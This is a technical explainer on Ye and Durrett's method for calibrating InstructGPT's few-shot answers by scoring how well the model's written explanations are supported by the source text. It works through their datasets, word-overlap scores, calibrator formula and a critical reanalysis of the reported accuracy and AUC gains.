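# Xi Ye and Greg Durrett's method of calibrating language model predictions by the reliability of their explanations

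## The problem and the signal the method uses

Explanation-based calibration is a technique for deciding how far to rely on each answer a language model gives. The model writes a short justification along with its answer, a separate procedure compares the justification with the source text, and the result raises or lowers the answer's probability. Xi Ye and Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin introduced the technique in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They found that models at the time often justified their answers with statements that the source text did not support. These unsupported explanations tended to come with wrong answers, so Ye and Durrett used them as a sign that an answer might be wrong.

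Ye and Durrett studied four models: OPT, the original GPT-3, and two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-001 (which they call InstructGPT) and text-davinci-002. They tested the calibration method only on InstructGPT. OpenAI withdrew both text-davinci models in January 2024, and current systems are far stronger, so the scores below don't reflect what current systems can do.

### Prompts, explanations and test questions

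In few-shot prompting, the model's input contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Ye and Durrett used about as many examples as GPT-3's input limit allowed, between 6 and 32 depending on the task. They repeated their accuracy experiments with five randomly drawn sets of examples because results vary with the examples chosen.

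The explanation in each solved example can go before or after the answer. The explain-then-predict format puts it before, as in chain-of-thought prompting, and predict-then-explain puts it after. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. An explanation can therefore influence the answer only if it comes first, at least when the model always picks the most probable next token, as it did in these experiments.

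The simplest of the three test sets, SYNTH, consists of made-up two-step questions. In one of them, Mary hangs out with Danielle and James with Thomas, while Christopher agrees with Kevin and Tiffany with Matthew. Danielle and Kevin are students, and Thomas and Matthew are plumbers. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the answer is Mary, because she hangs out with Danielle, who is a student. Ye and Durrett built every context from two verbs and two professions in all four combinations, so that no shortcut leads to the answer. A system that matched only the verb would have to pick between Mary and James and be right half the time. Without explanations, InstructGPT was right 54.8% of the time.

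ADVHOTPOT is closer to real use. Its questions come from an adversarial version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Ye and Durrett gave the model the two paragraphs it needed plus two decoys. In one example, the model must give the birth year of the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press. The relevant paragraph is about Keith Arthur Murdoch, born in 1885, and the decoys describe other journalists with the same middle name and date of death but different birth years.

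In E-SNLI, a model must decide whether a second sentence is true, false or neither, given the first. If the first sentence is "A person in black is bowling", then "The person is a girl" is neither, because not every person is a girl.

Putting explanations in the prompt did little to improve InstructGPT's accuracy. On ADVHOTPOT, explain-then-predict raised it from 53.2% to 58.2%. On E-SNLI, explain-then-predict lowered it from 56.8% to 41.8%, while predict-then-explain raised it to 59.4%. With every format, the model still got at least 40% of answers wrong on both datasets.

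### Why calibrate a model that is often wrong

Such a model can still be useful if there is a way to identify its doubtful answers. Strictly, a model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Ye and Durrett use "calibration" more broadly, for any adjustment of the model's probabilities after it makes a prediction. On E-SNLI, the adjustment can correct the system's answer by making a different label the most probable. On ADVHOTPOT, it changes only the confidence in an answer, which allows the system to respond when its confidence is highest and abstain otherwise.

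Ordinary accuracy scores give no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is part of the reason language models produce plausible falsehoods, because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a mistake and an abstention both score zero, a guess is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. Penalizing mistakes changes this incentive, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a model that refuses every question also makes no mistakes. A useful model has to abstain on the questions it is likely to get wrong and answer the rest. Some researchers train the answering model to do this. Others leave it unchanged and add a separate selector that decides whether to show its answer. Ye and Durrett's calibrator, a small trained model that adjusts the large model's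 probabilities, can serve as that selector.

Confidence estimates are also useful outside question answering. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) supplies them to AI agents, which must decide whether gathering more information is worth the money and time.

### Factuality, consistency and faithfulness

A calibrator needs evidence about which answers are doubtful. The model's own probabilities are one source. Ye and Durrett looked for another in the model's explanations, which they judged on two properties.

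Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual if the input text supports it. One ADVHOTPOT question is about the nationality of the photographer who made the artwork for the single "Crestfallen". The context identifies the photographer as Yelena Yemchuk, who is Ukrainian. InstructGPT wrote the nonfactual explanation that Yemchuk is Croatian, which is the nationality of someone in a decoy paragraph, and then answered "Croatian".

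Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual if the input text supports it, even if it is false about the world. For example, one decoy paragraph describes Tim Minchin, the Australian comedian, as a nineteenth-century President of the United States, and an explanation that repeated this would count as factual. Other researchers use these terms differently. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for support by a reference text, which is close to what Ye and Durrett call factuality, and "factual correctness" for a criterion that also includes truth about the world.

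Consistency means that the explanation, as a human reads it, entails the answer. The Yemchuk explanation is consistent because "Croatian" would be the right answer if Yemchuk were Croatian. An explanation can also be factual but inconsistent. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT correctly copied their birth dates, 1835 and 1808, but then answered "George Atzerodt".

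A separate question is whether an explanation is faithful, which here means that it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness must be distinguished from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. The distinction remains standard, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical test of whether seeing the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to closely related questions.

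Neither factuality nor consistency shows whether an explanation is faithful. InstructGPT might have picked Mary more or less at random and then written a justification that happened to fit the text.

Explanations can be useful for calibration even if they don't show how the model reached its answer, as an imaginary case from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. Suppose a system highlights random content words in its input whenever its output is correct, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, though the highlights reveal nothing about how it made its decisions. Ye and Durrett's signal could work the same way. It only requires bad explanations and wrong answers to occur together, which can be checked by counting how often they do.

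### How often bad explanations accompany wrong answers

Explanations on SYNTH follow a fixed template, so a short program can extract the names, the verb and the profession, and count which explanations are factual and which are consistent. An explanation is factual if both of its statements appear exactly in the context. It is consistent if its verb and profession match those in the question, its two statements share the linking person, and it picks out the person named in the answer.

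ADVHOTPOT explanations had to be judged by human readers, so Ye and Durrett annotated those for 250 test questions themselves, using the output from a single set of prompt examples. On 100 items that both of them judged for factuality, agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They also judged by hand whether each answer was correct, since automatic scoring can give no credit to "United States" when the reference answer is "US". Because they judged both answers and explanations, an obviously wrong answer may have led them to examine its explanation more closely.

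With explain-then-predict, 62.0% of InstructGPT's answers on ADVHOTPOT were correct and 79.6% of its explanations were factual. On 80.0% of items, either the answer was correct and the explanation factual, or the answer was wrong and the explanation nonfactual. These three percentages determine the whole two-by-two table of correctness and factuality. Of 250 items, 155 had correct answers, 199 had factual explanations, and 200 had both or neither. If *a* items had both, then 250 − 155 − 199 + *a*, or *a* − 104, had neither. The two groups total 200, so 2*a* − 104 = 200 and *a* = 152.

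| | Factual explanation | Nonfactual explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 152 | 3 | 155 |
| Wrong answer | 47 | 48 | 95 |
| Total | 199 | 51 | 250 |

A nonfactual explanation predicts a wrong answer more reliably than a factual one predicts a right answer. Of the 51 answers with nonfactual explanations, 48 were wrong, or about 94%. Of the 199 with factual explanations, 152 were right, or about 76%, a moderate improvement on the overall accuracy of 62%. A system that withheld every answer with a nonfactual explanation would lose three right answers and avoid 48 wrong ones, but it would still give the other 47 wrong answers. Even a perfect check of factuality would therefore miss about half of the errors on this test set, and Ye and Durrett's automatic method only approximates such a check by counting shared words.

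Even a perfect consistency check would not catch every wrong answer that has a factual explanation. Explanations were consistent on 91.2% of the items, so 22 were inconsistent. Even if all 22 were among the 47 wrong answers with factual explanations, the other 25 would have explanations that passed both tests. Some of these may rest on accurate but irrelevant statements, an easy mistake to make when the context includes decoy paragraphs.

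The 94% figure also depends on how often the model errs, and Ye and Durrett chose the ADVHOTPOT questions to include many that it got wrong. In the table, about 51% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones have nonfactual explanations. If those rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, roughly 74% of the answers with nonfactual explanations would be wrong. A nonfactual explanation would still be strong evidence of a wrong answer, though the 2% comes from only three items.

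### The signal depends on the prompt format

On SYNTH, the correctness of InstructGPT's answers matched the factuality of its explanations 89.6% of the time with predict-then-explain, but only 66.5% of the time with explain-then-predict. Factuality is a weak signal in the second format, because InstructGPT answered 58.5% of questions correctly and assuming that every answer was right would have worked almost as well.

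The better signal came from explanations written after the answer, even though these could not have influenced it. The design of SYNTH suggests a reason. Each question has exactly one answer, so a factual explanation that accompanies a wrong answer must be inconsistent with it. Explain-then-predict produced many inconsistent explanations. Ye's 2023 talk *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* gives the share of consistent explanations from InstructGPT on SYNTH as 64.8% for explain-then-predict and 95.2% for predict-then-explain. In one example from the talk, the question was who helps a farmer. The model wrote that Jessica is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly, and answered "Christopher". Both statements are in the context, but Kelly is a chef.

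Those explanations named the profession first ("Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle"). Ye and Durrett also tried the reverse order, in which Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student. Nearly all of InstructGPT's explanations then became consistent, and with explain-then-predict the match between factuality and correctness rose from 66.5% to 97.2%. The new order made the model's errors much easier to detect but did not improve its accuracy, which was 50.6% in this variant. Anyone who adopted the method would have to check the signal again for each new prompt.

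Consistency is generally the weaker indicator, mainly because few explanations are inconsistent. In the reversed-order SYNTH prompts, consistency matched correctness on only 53% to 55% of InstructGPT's answers. On E-SNLI with predict-then-explain, 98.8% of explanations were consistent but 62.0% of answers were right, so a consistency check could have flagged only about one answer in eighty. Ye and Durrett did not judge factuality on E-SNLI because its explanations often draw on common sense that the input sentences neither confirm nor contradict.

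Factuality and correctness were also linked for text-davinci-002, the strongest model in the study. On SYNTH, the two matched for 91.2% and 95.8% of its answers in the two formats. These rates are high partly because the model was more accurate. It answered between 81% and 87% of these questions correctly when its prompts included explanations, so assuming that every answer was right would have matched correctness that often. Factuality did better than this assumption, but by a much smaller margin than it did for InstructGPT with predict-then-explain.

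## How an explanation is scored and the prediction adjusted

### The earlier method: word importance

Ye and Durrett introduced their first explanation-based calibrator in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021). It predicted whether a model's answer was right from estimates of how much each word of the input had influenced that answer, rather than from written explanations. They presented this work at the ACL conference in 2022, a few months before the NeurIPS paper.

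The estimates came from two existing techniques, LIME and SHAP. Both hide random subsets of the input words, run the model on each altered input, and fit a simple formula to the results. In this formula, each word raises or lowers the answer's probability by a fixed amount, which is the word's importance.

Importance values for single words are hard to compare between questions, because every question has different words. Ye and Durrett therefore summed the values by category, for example over all proper nouns in the question or all verbs in the passage. These sums, the model's own probabilities and some simpler properties of the text made up 163 features for question answering. They fed the features to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and trained it on 500 questions to predict whether the model's answer was right. The forest's score then replaced the model's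 confidence.

The largest gain in question answering came on SQuAD-Adv, where each passage ends with a distractor sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. Ye and Durrett plotted the average quality of the answers against the share of questions answered, most confident first, and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is higher when good answers rank above bad ones. The AUC was 70.9 with the model's own probabilities, 77.4 with a random forest that used every feature except the importance values, and 83.9 when the forest also used LIME's importance values. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which are less artificial, the importance values added only between one and two points.

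On SQuAD-Adv, the random forest relied most on the importance of proper nouns in the question. Distractor sentences typically contain the wrong names, so an answer that depends on the names in the question is more likely to be right.

LIME and SHAP need many runs of the model, 2,048 for each question in these experiments. That was feasible with RoBERTa, the fairly small model that Ye and Durrett were calibrating, but not with GPT-3. In August 2022 OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for its largest models, and a prompt with explanations took about 2,000 tokens. One run therefore cost about $0.12, and the 2,048 runs for a single question would have cost about $246.

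In May 2022, in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, the preprint of their NeurIPS paper, Ye and Durrett replaced LIME's importance values with the explanation that the model writes alongside its answer. Checking this explanation requires no further runs of the model. LIME's values come from observing how the model's output changes with its input, whereas a written explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. But the explanation contains statements that a program can compare with the source text. For question answering, the method uses two features instead of 163: the answer's probability and a score for how well the text supports the explanation.

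### Filtering answers on SYNTH

Ye and Durrett used SYNTH, where a program can check factuality exactly, to show what a good check could achieve without any training. They took InstructGPT's five most probable answers, each followed by its explanation. OpenAI's interface would return no more than five. Their program went through the answers in order, rejected any whose explanation didn't exactly match the context, and kept the first one that passed.

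In one SYNTH example, Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician, and Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor. The question is who calls a governor. The model answered "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." The context doesn't contain "Nicholas is a governor", so the filter would reject Tiffany and try the next candidate. If the next candidate were Matthew, with the explanation that Richard is a governor and Matthew calls Richard, it would pass.

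The filter raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. In the 2023 talk, Ye describes the candidates as samples from the model and gives the gain as 54% to 74%. For comparison, Ye and Durrett trained RoBERTa and a similar model, DeBERTa, on 16 examples, the same number InstructGPT had in its prompt, and neither exceeded 50%. RoBERTa needed roughly 500 examples to master the task.

Some wrong answers still pass the filter, because it checks whether the statements are in the context but not whether they answer the question. "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a musician and Tiffany calls Nicholas" would pass. A consistency check would catch that answer, but a program that could perform both checks could also find the right answer without a language model. The experiment demonstrates the principle, and Ye and Durrett present it as a motivating example.

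The May 2022 preprint used the reverse sentence order, with the profession last, and reported a larger gain, from 54.8% to 84.2%. With that order and predict-then-explain, factuality matched correctness for 98.4% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 89.6% for the order in the final paper. On 250 questions, that is 4 mismatches instead of 26. In each mismatch, the filter either accepts a wrong answer because its explanation is factual or rejects a right answer because its explanation is nonfactual.

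The preprint's other figures show that only the first kind of mistake remained. InstructGPT answered 128 of the 250 questions correctly (51.2%) and gave factual explanations for 132 (52.8%). Since there were only four mismatches, all 128 right answers must have had factual explanations. The filter would therefore have kept every right first answer, and about 97% of the first answers it kept would have been right. The two starting figures may not be fully comparable, since 54.8% is also InstructGPT's accuracy on SYNTH with no explanations in the prompt, but this could explain only a small part of the difference between 74.8% and 84.2%.

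### Scoring an explanation by shared words

Exact matching is useless on ADVHOTPOT, where even a true explanation rarely repeats a sentence from Wikipedia word for word. Ye and Durrett replaced it with a factuality score between 0 and 1, based on the words that the explanation shares with the context. For one sentence *E* of the explanation, the score is

V(*E*) = the maximum, over all paragraphs *P*, of |*E* ∩ *P*| / |*E*|

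where |*E*| is the number of words in the sentence and |*E* ∩ *P*| is the number of those words that also occur in paragraph *P*. Taking the maximum means that a sentence needs the support of only one paragraph, but it can't get credit for words collected from several. The score for the whole explanation is the minimum over its sentences, because a single false sentence makes the explanation nonfactual.

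For E-SNLI, Ye and Durrett used a simpler score, the share of the explanation's words that occur in the premise. The premise is the first sentence of each pair and takes the place of the context.

Ye and Durrett considered using a trained inference model to judge whether the text supports an explanation. They decided against it because they wanted a method that treats the language model as a black box and doesn't depend on other models that need large amounts of training data.

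The "Crestfallen" question shows how the score works. One context paragraph includes the sentence "The single's artwork is by Yelena Yemchuk", and another describes Yemchuk as a Ukrainian professional photographer, painter and film director. The model's explanation had two sentences, and the second was false. The word counts in the table are for whole words and exclude the opening "First" and "Second" and the possessive ending in "Crestfallen's". The table also includes the score the second sentence would have received with the right nationality.

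| Sentence | Words found in the best paragraph | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crestfallen's artwork is done by Yelena Yemchuk | 6 of 7 (all but "done") | 0.86 |
| Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer | 4 of 5 (all but "Croatian") | 0.80 |
| Yelena Yemchuk is Ukrainian photographer | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

The false explanation scores 0.80, the lower of 0.86 and 0.80. The true one scores 0.86, the lower of 0.86 and 1.00. The wrong nationality lowers the score by only 0.06, even though it makes the answer wrong. The harmless word "done" lowers the true explanation's score by 0.14 from a perfect 1.00.

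The error would not have lowered the explanation's score if the model had copied Yemchuk's full description and changed only the nationality. Ten of the 11 words in that sentence would have matched, for a score of 0.91. The first sentence would then have had the lower score, so the false explanation would have received 0.86, the same as a true one.

Scores are also hard to compare between questions. Another ADVHOTPOT question asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. The context gives 24 for *Seito Shokun!*, the manga in question, and 64 for a decoy. The model wrote that Shōji's most famous manga is *Seito Shokun!* and that it has 64 chapters. By the same count, this explanation scores 0.60. With the right number it would still have scored only 0.75, because the relevant paragraphs lack words like "most", "famous" and "has". That is lower than the score of the false explanation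 about Yemchuk, so no single cutoff could separate true from false explanations across the two questions.

Word order makes no difference to the score either. "James punches Jonathan" and "Jonathan punches James" share exactly the same words with any paragraph.

These are general weaknesses of word overlap. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of methods for checking language models' factual claims, notes that text can overlap heavily with a source and still be false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that overlap measures also make hallucination detectors look better than they are. When a language model graded factual accuracy instead, using a procedure the researchers had validated against human judgments, every detector's performance dropped steeply.

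Ye and Durrett nevertheless found that overlap worked fairly well for their tasks. This is probably in part because the ADVHOTPOT explanations in the prompt stay close to the wording of the context. A model that imitates them will mostly reuse the context's words, so a word from outside the context is more likely to mean that the model made something up than it would in freer prose. The score can also be useful without being right about every explanation, as long as wrong answers tend to have lower scores and the next step weights the score appropriately.

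### The calibrator

The calibrator assigns that weight. It extends a standard way of correcting a model's probabilities, which is to rescale them with the formula

p̂ = softmax(Wp + b)

Here p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The weights and constants produce a new score for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their total. Ye and Durrett add the factuality score, v, to the end of the list:

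p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

On E-SNLI, which has three labels, adding v increases the number of weights from nine to twelve. On ADVHOTPOT, p is the probability of the model's answer, so the calibrator has only two inputs, p and v.

To train the calibrator, Ye and Durrett needed some labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. They ran InstructGPT on these examples with the usual prompt, recorded the probabilities and the factuality score for each, and fitted W and b so that the adjusted probabilities came closer to the known answers. InstructGPT generated the explanations for the extra examples, so nobody had to write them. On ADVHOTPOT, Ye and Durrett wrote explanations for only the six examples in the prompt and used 32 or 64 labelled questions in total. On E-SNLI, they used 32 examples with explanations and up to 128 labels. The calibrator let them use examples that would not have fitted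 in the prompt.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that training on ADVHOTPOT produced a weight of 2 on p, a weight of 6 on v and a constant of −6. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, softmax reduces to the logistic function, so the adjusted confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2p + 6v − 6.

| | p | v | s | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
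| Answer B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |

The model was more confident in answer A, but answer B ranks higher after the adjustment. A system that could answer only one of the two questions would now give B.

The order of the answers depends only on the ratio between the two weights. In this example the ratio is three to one, so an extra 0.1 of factuality score makes up for a probability that is 0.3 lower. The constant changes the stated confidence but not the order. Without v, a calibrator of this form could not improve the ranking on ADVHOTPOT, because every answer keeps its place when p is the only input and has a positive weight.

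However, training can't fix the flaws in the word count. Answer A has the same factuality score as the false "Crestfallen" explanation. If that explanation had been true, with a score of 0.86, A's adjusted confidence would have risen only to 0.72, and A would still have ranked below B.

### Reliability or a cue to the label on E-SNLI

On ADVHOTPOT, as long as v has a positive weight, a low v always reduces confidence in the model's answer. On E-SNLI, by contrast, each of the three labels has its own weight on v, and v changes a label's score by the same amount whichever label InstructGPT predicted.

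Suppose that "neither" has a weight of −3 on v and the other two labels have a weight of zero (these numbers are also invented). An explanation with a v of 0.5 lowers the score of "neither" by 1.5, and one with a v of 0.2 lowers it by only 0.6, so low overlap favors "neither". If InstructGPT predicted "true", a low v counts against its prediction, as a measure of reliability should. But if it predicted "neither", a low v counts in favor of the prediction, even though the explanation has less support in the premise.

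The score could therefore improve accuracy on E-SNLI partly by helping to predict the right label, without measuring how reliable the explanation is. Ye and Durrett say that factuality hardly applies to these explanations and that they use the overlap score only by analogy.

Explanations in this dataset contain strong cues to the label. In *e-SNLI*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained a network to guess the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) observes that the explanations largely follow templates specific to each label.

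Overlap with the premise probably varies with the label too, because of the instructions given to the explanation writers. Camburu and colleagues asked them to highlight the important words first and then use at least half of them in the explanation. The writers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for "true" pairs, but were allowed to highlight only words in the second sentence for "neither" pairs.

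The paper's opening examples, one for each label, fit this pattern. For the "true" pair, the premise describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". Six of its 12 words are in the premise, so it scores 0.50. The explanation for the "neither" pair, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", shares three of its 11 words with its premise and scores 0.27. The explanation for the "false" pair also scores 0.27. All three explanations are sound, so the differences in score don't reflect reliability, though three examples are too few to establish a pattern.

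InstructGPT had 32 such explanations in its prompt, so the ones it wrote probably followed similar patterns. It wrote each explanation after choosing a label, and the calibrator already had the label probabilities, so v could add only a limited amount by indicating which label was chosen. But v may also reflect the sentence pair itself. When the second sentence introduces something that the premise doesn't mention, the explanation usually has to mention it, which lowers the overlap. In such cases, "neither" is often the right label.

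Grouping the answers by predicted label would help separate the two possibilities. If v measures reliability, right answers should score higher than wrong ones in all three groups. If low overlap is mainly a sign that the correct label is "neither", right answers should score lower than wrong ones where InstructGPT predicted "neither".

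## What gains were reported and where they came from

Ye and Durrett tested the trained calibrator on 250 E-SNLI items and 250 ADVHOTPOT questions. They ran each experiment with five randomly drawn sets of training examples and reported the mean and standard deviation. On each dataset they calibrated the explanation format that had given InstructGPT the higher accuracy, which was predict-then-explain on E-SNLI and explain-then-predict on ADVHOTPOT.

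The calibrator learns from more labelled examples than fit in the prompt, so a fair comparison must let other methods use those labels too. The baseline was plain few-shot prompting, with no explanations and no extra labels. Nearest-neighbor prompting used the extra labels by filling the prompt for each test item with the labelled examples most similar to it. Probability-only calibration used the same formula as the full calibrator but left out the factuality score. A calibrator from Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) replaced that score with the long list of numbers RoBERTa uses to represent a text. Ye and Durrett also trained RoBERTa itself to do E-SNLI, without InstructGPT.

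### Accuracy on E-SNLI

The table gives mean accuracy in percent. The label counts include the 32 examples in the prompt.

| Method | 32 labels | 64 labels | 96 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on the labels | 40.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 | 54.9 |
| Few-shot | 56.8 | – | – | – |
| Few-shot, nearest neighbors | – | – | – | 58.9 |
| Few-shot, probability-only calibration | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
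| Predict-then-explain | 59.4 | – | – | – |
| Predict-then-explain, probability-only calibration | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Predict-then-explain, calibration with factuality score | 64.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

With 128 labels, the full calibrator reached 68.5%, which is 11.7 points above plain few-shot prompting. Putting explanations in the prompt added 2.6 points, recalibrating the probabilities alone added 6.0, and scoring the explanations for factuality added the remaining 3.1, only about a quarter of the total gain.

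Recalibration can raise accuracy without new information about an item by correcting a general bias toward one label. If InstructGPT answered "true" too often, for example, lowering the constant for "true" would switch its least certain "true" answers to another label. Without any explanations, probability-only calibration raised the accuracy of plain few-shot prompting by 7.1 points, to 63.9%, which is well over half of the total gain. Using explanations in both the prompt and the calibrator added the other 4.6 points.

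The other ways of using 128 labels did worse. Nearest-neighbor prompting gained 2.1 points over plain few-shot prompting, though Ye and Durrett give the figure as 3.3 in their text. RoBERTa, trained on the same labels, scored below plain few-shot prompting.

The factuality score was hardly worth adding with 64 or fewer labels, but it helped substantially with more. Compared with probability-only calibration of the same predictions, it changed accuracy by −0.2 points with 32 labels, +0.4 with 64, +2.2 with 96 and +3.1 with 128. Probability-only calibration stopped improving at 64 labels, while the full calibrator was still improving at 128, the largest number tested, so more labels might have produced a larger gain.

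The Zhang calibrator, which uses RoBERTa's representation as its extra input, helps show whether any extra input would have done as well as the factuality score. Ye and Durrett write in the final paper that it performed about as well as probability-only calibration on E-SNLI, but the results table omits it. The preprint gives the figure as 65.9%. The factuality score was therefore more useful than RoBERTa's representation, although the comparison is a little unfair to the Zhang calibrator, which had to fit weights for hundreds of numbers with very few labels. The wording of E-SNLI explanations also varies with the label, so some of the 3.1 points may reflect cues to the right label, which overall accuracy can't separate from reliability.

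### Ranking answers on ADVHOTPOT

The calibrator can't change the answers on ADVHOTPOT, so Ye and Durrett measured its effect by the area under the curve (AUC), as in their earlier work. The curve here plots accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered, so the AUC is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of coverage.

Suppose a system has four answers that are, from most to least confident, right, wrong, right and right. Its accuracy is 100% if it gives only the first answer, 50% if it gives the first two, 67% for three and 75% for all four, an average of 73%. Moving the wrong answer to the end raises the average to 94%. No order can reach 100%, because the wrong answer is always included when the system gives all four.

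The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any model. If a share *a* of its answers is right, a perfect ranking keeps accuracy at 100% until coverage reaches *a*. Beyond that point, accuracy at coverage *c* is *a*/*c*. The area under this curve is

maximum AUC = *a* − *a* ln *a*

which is equivalent to a formula that Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) derived for error rates in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Explain-then-predict was right 58.2% of the time, so its ceiling is about 89.7. A random ranking would score about 58.2, since the answers given would be no better on average than the answers withheld.

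| Prompt format | Random ranking | Uncalibrated | Calibrated, 32 labels | Calibrated, 64 labels | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 53.2 | 59.6 | – | – | 86.8 |
| Explain-then-predict | 58.2 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 89.7 |
| Predict-then-explain | 51.5 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 62.6 | 85.7 |

The best result, 68.8, is 9.2 points above plain few-shot prompting. Ye and Durrett report a 7-point improvement over few-shot prompting, but that figure is closer to the 7.5-point gap over the nearest-neighbor baseline, which scored 61.3.

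Switching to explain-then-predict produced 4.8 of the 9.2 points, and the calibrator produced the other 4.4. The first gain has little to do with identifying which answers to trust, because explain-then-predict was 5.0 points more accurate, and a more accurate model gets a higher AUC even if it ranks its answers no better. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) mention this bias in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a study of systems that can abstain.

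One way to avoid the bias is to measure how far a ranking gets from random toward perfect. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, lists this ratio as PRR. Calculated from the average figures above, PRR is about 19% for few-shot prompting and 20% for uncalibrated explain-then-predict, so explanations in the prompt barely improved the ranking. The calibrator raised PRR to 34% for explain-then-predict and from 20% to 32% for predict-then-explain. The two improvements are nearly the same, even though the calibrated AUC was 6 points lower for predict-then-explain.

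### Why the AUC gain must come from the explanation score

A probability-only baseline was needed to isolate the effect of the factuality score on E-SNLI. The uncalibrated result already serves as that baseline on ADVHOTPOT, because rescaling the probability alone with a positive weight keeps the answers in the same order and so can't change the AUC. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the corresponding result for AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

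The 64 labels could therefore improve the ranking only by teaching the calibrator how much weight to give the factuality score relative to the probability. This makes the 4.4-point gain better evidence that the factuality score helps than the much larger gain on E-SNLI, most of which had other causes. Rabanser and Papernot reached a similar conclusion about abstaining systems in general, finding in experiments on images and text that rescaling confidence did little to improve the choice of which questions to answer, while calibrators that used additional features did better.

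The choice of feature also seems to matter. With 64 labels, the Zhang calibrator reached an AUC of 66.1, only 1.7 points above uncalibrated explain-then-predict. Ye and Durrett also found that their own calibrator helped most when the system answered fewer than half of the questions, a range in which an abstaining system might well operate.

### How strong the evidence is

The ADVHOTPOT results had standard deviations of about 3 AUC points across training sets, so an average of five results has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the calibrated and uncalibrated runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the 4.4-point difference is about 1.9, so the gain is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. A run-by-run comparison might resolve this uncertainty, but Ye and Durrett published only the averages. They also write that the calibrator can be effective with as few as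 32 examples. At that size, the gain for explain-then-predict was 1.6 points, well within the noise, though predict-then-explain gained 3.8.

The E-SNLI gain is clearer by this measure, since the factuality score added 3.1 points with 128 labels, about three times the standard error. However, these standard deviations reflect only the choice of training examples, because the test items were the same throughout. On 250 items, 3.1 points is a net gain of about eight right answers. Whether the gain would hold on other items depends on how many answers the score corrected and how many it made wrong, and the paper reports only the net result.

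Ye and Durrett built the ADVHOTPOT test set by running few-shot prompting on 1,000 questions, then randomly picking 125 that it got right and 125 that it got wrong. This selection can distort comparisons between prompt formats. Suppose few-shot prompting and explain-then-predict each got 70% of all questions right, including 10% that the other got wrong. In a balanced sample, few-shot prompting would score 50% and explain-then-predict about 60%, even though they did equally well on the full set. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because the reported few-shot accuracy averages five different prompts, but some of the 4.8 points from switching format could come from the selection. This is less of a concern for the 4.4 points from the calibrator, since the calibrated and uncalibrated systems give the same answers.

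InstructGPT's many wrong answers on the test set also leave unusual room for better ranking. In the 2023 talk, Ye reports that text-davinci-002 reaches 82.4% accuracy on ADVHOTPOT with explain-then-predict. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking scores only 16 AUC points above a random one, compared with 31.5 for InstructGPT. If the calibrator closed the same additional share of that gap, it would gain about 2.2 points instead of 4.4, but this is only a guess because the calibrator was tested only on InstructGPT.

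Changing the model was more effective than calibrating the old one. According to Ye's talk, text-davinci-002 with plain few-shot prompting got 69.1% on E-SNLI, slightly more than InstructGPT with explanations, 128 labels and the full calibrator. On ADVHOTPOT, text-davinci-002 got 77.7%, so even a random ranking of its answers would have had a higher AUC than InstructGPT's best.

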